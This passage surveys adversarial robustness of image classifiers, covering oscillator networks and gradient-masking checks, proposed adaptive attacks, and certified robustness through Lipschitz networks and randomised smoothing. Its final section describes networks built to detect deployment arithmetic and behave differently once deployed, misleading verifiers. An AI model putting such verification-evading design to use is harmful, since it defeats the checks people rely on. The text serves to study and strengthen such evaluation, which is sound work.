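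That noise could be spoiling the attacks. Suppose a steady pull towards 20° is so strong that γ times its length is 10. An arrow that starts at 0° overshoots to 74°, swings back to −9°, then goes to 69°, and never settles. Without the projection, most of the pull lengthens the arrow instead of turning it, so the same arrow goes to 18° and then 20°. Overshooting also magnifies small differences near the target, so arrows that start at 18° and 19° are 8° apart after one update. A network with many such arrows could have gradients as useless to an attacker as those of k-WTA. The example fits the loss of robustness without Proj, but it doesn't explain the loss at N = 4, since an arrow can overshoot in any number of dimensions.

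Miyato and colleagues also found that adversarial images for AKOrN made sense to a person at a perturbation budget of 64/255. Zhang and colleagues later broke the multi-resolution ensemble, which had a similar property.

### Oscillatory Predictive Learning

In September 2026, Habibi and colleagues added a training stage to AKOrN and called the combination Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL). Before learning any labels, the network learns to predict its internal representation of one altered copy of an image from its representation of another. This method, X-PhiNet, is inspired by a theory about the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The network then goes through ordinary training on labelled clean images.

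With N = 2, OPL has 86.81% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and keeps 76.63% under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, with 20 draws per gradient. On CIFAR-100 it keeps 50.44%. AKOrN alone keeps 64.98% in the same test, and a ResNet-50 with X-PhiNet keeps 0.17%, so the oscillators are essential. The CIFAR-10 result is slightly above the leading adversarially trained model's 75.3%, but it comes from a different and weaker test. Habibi and colleagues estimate that training OPL took 358 times less computation than training another top model.

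The paper uses the randomised version of AutoAttack, which contains only two attacks, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. Both follow gradients, so the paper adds several checks for gradient masking, all on CIFAR-10 in the L-infinity norm at 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 77.90% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 76.51% |
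| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| AutoAttack for randomised models | 76.63% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 81.81% |
| PGD examples transferred from a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

Two of these checks raise no concern. Accuracy falls as PGD takes more steps, which Habibi and colleagues consider consistent with informative gradients. Square Attack does less damage than the gradient attacks, as expected when gradients are informative. However, Square Attack searches by trial and error, and the network's random starting arrows make it harder to tell whether a trial has helped.

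Transferred examples, made without access to OPL, lowered its accuracy by 16.2 points, while the white-box attacks lowered it by only 10.2. This is a standard warning sign, and it means that the white-box attacks were too weak. If an image counts as correct only when OPL classifies it correctly under both AutoAttack and the transferred examples, accuracy is between 60.4%, if the two attacks succeeded on entirely different images, and 70.6%, if the transferred examples succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did.

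AKOrN alone does not show this sign, with 67.05% accuracy on transferred examples and 64.98% under AutoAttack. X-PhiNet's accuracy is 11.7 points higher than AKOrN's against the white-box attack but only 3.5 points higher on transferred examples. Much of the new training stage's apparent benefit may come from making gradients harder to follow.

Even 70.59% is low for a transfer test. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which had similar clean accuracy, kept 86.0% accuracy on examples transferred from a network with standard training and 45.8% under PGD. The k-WTA network kept 62.6% on transferred examples, then 0% under a later attack. These comparisons are rough because the source networks and attack settings differed, but OPL's accuracy on transferred examples falls between that of a moderately robust network and that of one with no robustness.

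Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that "stronger adaptive attacks may further reduce robust accuracy", and they do not treat the AutoAttack result as a worst case.

### Why the result depends on two dimensions

Changing the oscillator dimension from 2 to 4 raises OPL's clean accuracy to 92.06% and lowers its accuracy under attack to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues take this as evidence that robustness depends on the dynamics, not on the network's capacity. They conjecture that in two dimensions the arrows have to agree so closely that single features cannot follow an attacker's gradient independently, while in four dimensions a perturbation could move the arrows without disturbing their agreement. They predict similar sudden changes in other networks built on two-dimensional rotations, but say they have no theory for determining in advance which settings will be robust.

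Gradient masking would also produce this collapse. If the two-dimensional arrows fluctuate and the four-dimensional ones do not, gradient attacks would fail on the first network and succeed on the second, even if both were equally vulnerable. The resistance to transferred examples counts against the extreme version of this explanation, because that resistance doesn't depend on hidden gradients. However, the k-WTA network also resisted transferred examples.

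In the longer list of experiments, a version of OPL without random starting arrows kept 76.81% accuracy under attack. The dynamics themselves, rather than the randomness, must therefore make the attacks difficult, and averaging over more random draws would achieve little. The list also includes two runs with identical settings that kept 75.85% and 30.13% accuracy under attack. Five runs of the main configuration varied by less than a point, so the table may omit a setting that differed between the two runs. If it doesn't, the robustness is far less reproducible than the main result suggests.

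### Attacks that would decide the matter

Neither paper describes an attack designed around the oscillators. The version without randomness is the best target, because it allows the standard AutoAttack with all four of its attacks and would return outputs without random noise to Square Attack's queries. Repeated runs of Square Attack would also be useful, since restarts have considerably lowered the accuracy of other unusual designs.

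The attack on k-WTA is the most obvious one to copy. The OPL test uses 20 draws per gradient, which vary the starting arrows but not the image. If the loss is jagged, the attacker has to average over thousands of slightly different images.

A substitute gradient might take less compute. The attacker could run the real network on the forward pass, then use smaller update steps or omit the projection on the backward pass. Removing the projection made AKOrN easy to attack. The attacker could also transfer examples from a network more similar to OPL than a ResNet-50 is. An oscillator network with N = 4 would suit this well, because it shares most of OPL's design, and gradient attacks against it almost always succeed.

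Larger perturbation budgets would check all of these attacks, since accuracy should then fall to zero. If OPL kept 60% accuracy at 8/255 after such tests, it would be far more robust than any other network without adversarial training that has survived an adaptive attack. Habibi and colleagues provide their code and ran every experiment on a single graphics card, so an outside group could run most of these attacks with little compute.

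## Can an architecture guarantee its own robustness?

Any robust accuracy measured by attack can fall when someone finds a better attack. A certificate for a given image does not have this weakness, because it is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the label. Some architectures produce a certificate with every classification, because their layers cannot increase the distance between two inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a survey of such networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), describes this as the guarantee that needs the least computation of any currently known, since it takes only one run of the network. These guarantees cover only small perturbations, and the certified share of images is far below the share that the best adversarially trained networks classify correctly under attack.

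An image's certified radius is the largest budget that its certificate covers. Certified accuracy at a given budget is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least that budget. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give an upper bound.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

A function F has a Lipschitz constant of at most L if, for any two inputs x and x′,

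‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

A function is L-Lipschitz if its outputs are never more than L times as far apart as its inputs. When one layer feeds another, their constants multiply, so if the first at most doubles distances and the second at most triples them, together they increase distances at most sixfold. In the L2 norm, a linear layer's constant is its largest singular value, which is the most it stretches any input, and ReLU's constant is 1.

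Ordinary convolutional networks therefore also have a finite bound on their Lipschitz constant, but it is usually far too high to be useful. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every distance unchanged, yet the product of their constants is 4. After 20 such pairs, the bound is about a trillion, although the true constant is still 1.

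Now take a network whose map from image to class scores is 1-Lipschitz in the L2 norm. A perturbation of length r moves the list of scores by a Euclidean distance of at most r. To change the label, it has to close the gap m between the top score and another one. The shortest way to do this is to lower the top score by m/2 and raise the other by m/2, which moves the list by

√( (m/2)² + (m/2)² ) = m / √2

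No perturbation shorter than m/√2 can change the label. If the network's constant is L instead of 1, the radius is m / (L√2).

For example, if the scores are 2.1, 1.6 and 0.3, the gap between the top two is 0.5, which gives a radius of 0.354, or about 90/255. Researchers usually report L2 certificates at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, so this image is certified at the first two budgets but not the third.

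A large gap between the top two class scores guarantees little robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is small. Brau and colleagues plot this gap around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. In an ordinary 56-layer residual network, the gap is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The other, a 1-Lipschitz network, certifies a radius of 0.24 around the same image.

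A small Lipschitz constant also certifies little unless the gap between the top two scores is large, so training has to widen that gap. One method, GloRo, adds a "don't know" class whose score is the second-highest score plus √2 · L · ε. In the example above, at a budget of 72/255, the extra class scores 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.0. This is below the top score of 2.1, so the image is certified. At 108/255 the extra class scores 2.2, so the image is no longer certified. Training with the usual loss then pushes the correct class's score above that of the extra class.

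### Layers that do not stretch distances

Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weights by their largest singular value, which makes the layer's Lipschitz constant 1. This shrinks every other direction by the same factor. Singular values of 4 and 1, for example, become 1 and 0.25, and ten such layers in a row can shrink a difference in the weaker direction to about a millionth of its size. The gaps between class scores tend to shrink too, which reduces the size of the perturbations that the certificates cover.

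An orthogonal layer avoids this because all its singular values are 1. It rotates or reflects its input, so all distances stay the same. Parseval networks, an early design from 2017, used a training penalty to push weights towards orthogonality, but the weights only came close, so the bound was not strict. Later designs let training adjust an unrestricted table of numbers θ and convert it into an orthogonal one. One conversion subtracts the transpose, A = θ − θᵀ, and computes

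exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

where I is the identity matrix. The result is orthogonal whatever θ is. For a layer with two inputs, it is a rotation, and θ sets the angle.

Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal because the same weights act at every position. Several designs first apply a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution into a separate small matrix for each frequency. They then make each matrix orthogonal and transform the result back, so every layer needs two extra transforms.

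Activation functions can also reduce the distance between two points to zero. The points (3, −4) and (3, −1) are 3 apart, but ReLU maps both to (3, 0). GroupSort instead sorts the values within small groups, so (−4, 3) becomes (3, −4) and its length stays 5.

Skip connections need care as well. If f is 1-Lipschitz, x + f(x) can still double distances, and the bound doubles with every block. A design called CPL replaces the sum with

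x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b)

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. This is 1-Lipschitz for any weights. With a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, it equals −|x|, whose slope is always 1 or −1.

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) introduced LiResNet, which keeps the path beside the skip connection linear. The sum x + Wx is then a single linear layer with weights I + W, and the training program can bound its Lipschitz constant directly. If W multiplies its input by −0.5, adding the constants of the skip connection (1) and W (0.5) gives a bound of 1.5, but the true constant is 0.5. LiResNet provided the first deterministic certificates on ImageNet.

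Transformers do not fit this scheme because the weights in an attention layer depend on the input they multiply. The layer's response to a small change in the input therefore has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built a network without attention or convolutions. Each block mixes the channels at each position with an orthogonal matrix, then moves a quarter of the channels by one pixel in one of four directions. They proved that a single-channel convolution that preserves all distances can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the network could no longer combine information from different positions. They train the network by rotating the matrices slightly at each step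 instead of computing them from θ, which takes little enough computation to work for networks with two billion parameters.

### Distance neurons for the L-infinity norm

These L2 certificates offer little protection against L-infinity attacks. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation within the usual L-infinity budget can have an L2 norm about four times the largest L2 budget in most certification studies.

A designer could make each layer 1-Lipschitz in the L-infinity norm, which requires the absolute values of each neuron's weights to add up to at most 1. But then a neuron with many inputs cannot respond strongly to each one separately. If it has 3,072 equal weights, changing one input from 0 to 1 changes the output by at most 1/3,072.

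Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that adding layers does not remove this limit. In one example, the classifier must detect whether a list of d zeros and ones contains any ones. Different lists differ by 1 in at least one place, so an ideal classifier could tolerate changes of up to 0.5 per value. On some datasets for this task, however, an ordinary 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of at most 1/(2d). With 3,072 inputs, that is about 0.04 of a colour step. Taking the largest input would solve the task and is 1-Lipschitz, but weighted sums followed by ordinary activation functions cannot approximate it while remaining 1-Lipschitz.

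Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, replaced the weighted sum with a distance:

u(x) = max over i of |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b

If the weights are (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), b is 0 and the input is (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), the differences are 0.1, 0.5 and 0, so the output is the largest of them, 0.5. If every input changes by at most 0.03, every difference changes by at most 0.03, and so does the output. A network of such neurons is therefore 1-Lipschitz at any depth. An attacker with budget ε can lower the top score by at most ε and raise another by at most ε, so the certified radius is half the gap between the top two scores.

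These networks are hard to train because only the input with the largest difference affects the output, which leaves most weights with a gradient of zero. Zhang and colleagues began training with a smoother distance and gradually sharpened it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, found that a loss based on the gap does not measure robustness at the start of this training, because the theoretical bound for a six-layer network with 5,120 units per layer is then roughly 600 instead of 1. They used cross-entropy early in training and moved to a gap-based loss as the distance sharpened. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 33.3% to 40.1%.

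The alternative is to keep an ordinary ReLU network and train it so that a separate program can verify it. Interval bound propagation, for example, tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, their difference lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The intervals widen at each layer, and training has to keep them narrow enough to separate the classes. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) combine this with training the network to give adversarial examples the same class probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher gives the clean images. They report the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks on several benchmarks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still describes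 Lipschitz-based methods as the undisputed leaders.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies any classifier, whatever its architecture. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible L2 guarantee for this vote. If the winning class has a probability of at least p on a noisy copy, and p is above one half, the certified radius is

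R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.32 and a share of 99% gives 0.58. Doubling σ would double these radii if the shares stayed the same, but noisier images are harder to classify.

The formula is another Lipschitz certificate. Averaging over noise keeps Φ⁻¹(p) from changing by more than 1/σ per unit of distance, however erratic the original classifier is. The winning class loses its majority when p falls to one half, where Φ⁻¹(p) is zero, so an attacker has to move the image by at least σ · Φ⁻¹(p), with p taken at the original image.

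Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it from samples. The usual practice is to take 100,000 noisy copies and allow a 0.1% chance that the estimate of p is too high (Voráček and Hein, 2022, *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*). Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Jung and Szyller used 10,000 copies on CIFAR-10, which lowers that ceiling to about 3.2σ.

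Sampling makes smoothing thousands of times slower than running the same network once. Hu and colleagues note that most studies therefore test at most 1,000 images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used 250 ImageNet images, and a score of 45% on a sample of that size has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Smoothing is also poorly suited to the L-infinity norm, where the largest radius it can usefully certify shrinks with the square root of the number of input values.

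### The best certified accuracies

The table gives L2 results on CIFAR-10 that Hu and colleagues collected or measured. Cayley and BRONet use orthogonal layers, and AOL uses nearly orthogonal ones.

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | no | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
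| AOL (2022) | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
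| LipNeXt (2026) | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

More data helps most at the larger perturbation budgets. Generated images add 6.0 points to the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt at 36/255 and 11.6 points at 108/255. The choice of layer matters less. In a comparison that used generated images, seven earlier ways of limiting the Lipschitz constant scored between 76.4% and 78.3% at 36/255. Cayley layers reached 77.7% in that comparison, 16 points more than in 2021, so most of the progress since then seems to come from the rest of the network, the training recipe and the data.

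At RobustBench's L2 budget of 0.5, the leading CIFAR-10 model keeps 87.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best LipNeXt network certifies 55.8% of images at the smaller budget of 108/255, about 0.42, so it can certify at most that share at 0.5, which leaves a gap of at least 31 points. In the L-infinity norm at 8/255, the distance network certifies 40.1%, while the leading adversarially trained model keeps 75.3% accuracy under attack. The certified networks may be more vulnerable, but their certificates may also underestimate the distance to the decision boundary, and both gaps combine these effects. Attacking the certified networks with AutoAttack at the same budgets would separate the two.

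On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for two L2 budgets.

| Network | Parameters | L2 budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

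LipNeXt has more than 20 times as many parameters as BRONet, but at 36/255 it certifies only 0.5 percentage points more of the images. However, LipNeXt did not use generated images, and without them BRONet certifies 37.6%.

Smoothing does much better at large radii. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists 45% at a radius of 1 and 28% at a radius of 2 for smoothing combined with adversarial training. Methods that first remove the noise with a diffusion model do even better, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports new records for them on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) notes that no one has shown that the gap between Lipschitz networks and smoothing is fundamental. These figures can't be compared fairly with RobustBench's ImageNet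 rankings, which cover only the L-infinity norm.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same for all nearby images, but the label may still be wrong. If a network confidently misclassifies an image, the certificate guarantees the same error on all nearby images. Certified accuracy excludes these cases, but a user who does not know the true label cannot identify them.

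The certified perturbations are also very small. Within an L2 radius of 36/255, an attacker can change one colour value by 36 steps, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.65 of a step each. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, a radius of 1 allows a change of about 0.66 of a step to every value. Even a slight rotation usually exceeds these limits. Researchers can certify other kinds of change if they define a suitable distance, and one group has done this for text, measuring the radius in edits.

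Larger certificates reduce clean accuracy. LipNeXt's clean accuracy on ImageNet falls from 57.0% to 41.0% when Hu and colleagues train it for a budget of 1 instead of 36/255. The most robust ImageNet model on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 78.8% but no guarantee. AOL shows the same trade-off on CIFAR-10, where it has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 and the lowest clean accuracy among the networks trained without generated images.

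### Faulty certifiers and rounding errors

The proofs assume exact arithmetic and a correct program. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found bugs in the original GloRo program. They took an undefended digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which does not change the network's answers. The program then computed a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. The program reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1.58, although they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

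Many programs estimate a layer's largest singular value with power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, the estimated Lipschitz constant is too small and the certified radius too large. Gram iteration avoids this by approaching the true value from above.

Rounding can also invalidate smoothing's certificates. Computers round every sum, so adding noise to a particular colour value can never produce certain numbers. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that checks for these numbers to recognise which image the noise was added to. It had 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They also provide a corrected procedure that needs almost no extra computation. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, it gave nearly the same certificates as the usual procedure.

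Those failures needed a specially built network, but Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked unmodified networks. They searched just inside the certified radius, where a rounding error can change the result, and succeeded on up to 15% of the images they tried against a digit classifier. The success rate was lower when they also accounted for rounding in the measured length of the perturbation.

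Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much rounding affects Lipschitz certificates. On three normally trained networks, false certificates existed only at radii of about 0.000002 or less, and a search at the standard budgets found none among the test images. Murray then added a million to every unit in a digit classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but the large numbers magnify the rounding errors. The network kept 98.33% accuracy, and 24 of its 9,549 certificates at a budget of 0.3 were false. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 network made at least 7.9% of its certificates false.

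Rounding at standard precision therefore poses little risk to an honest developer, but it can endanger someone who receives a network from a stranger. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of a computer's arithmetic and behave differently once deployed. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. Murray proposes calculating the largest possible rounding error for every input within the budget and requiring the gap between the scores to cover that error too. The check takes milliseconds per image and rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false, but he has so far tested it only on small, fully connected networks. LipNeXt, by contrast, trains in a 16-bit number format, and Brau and colleagues caution that its guarantee depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process.
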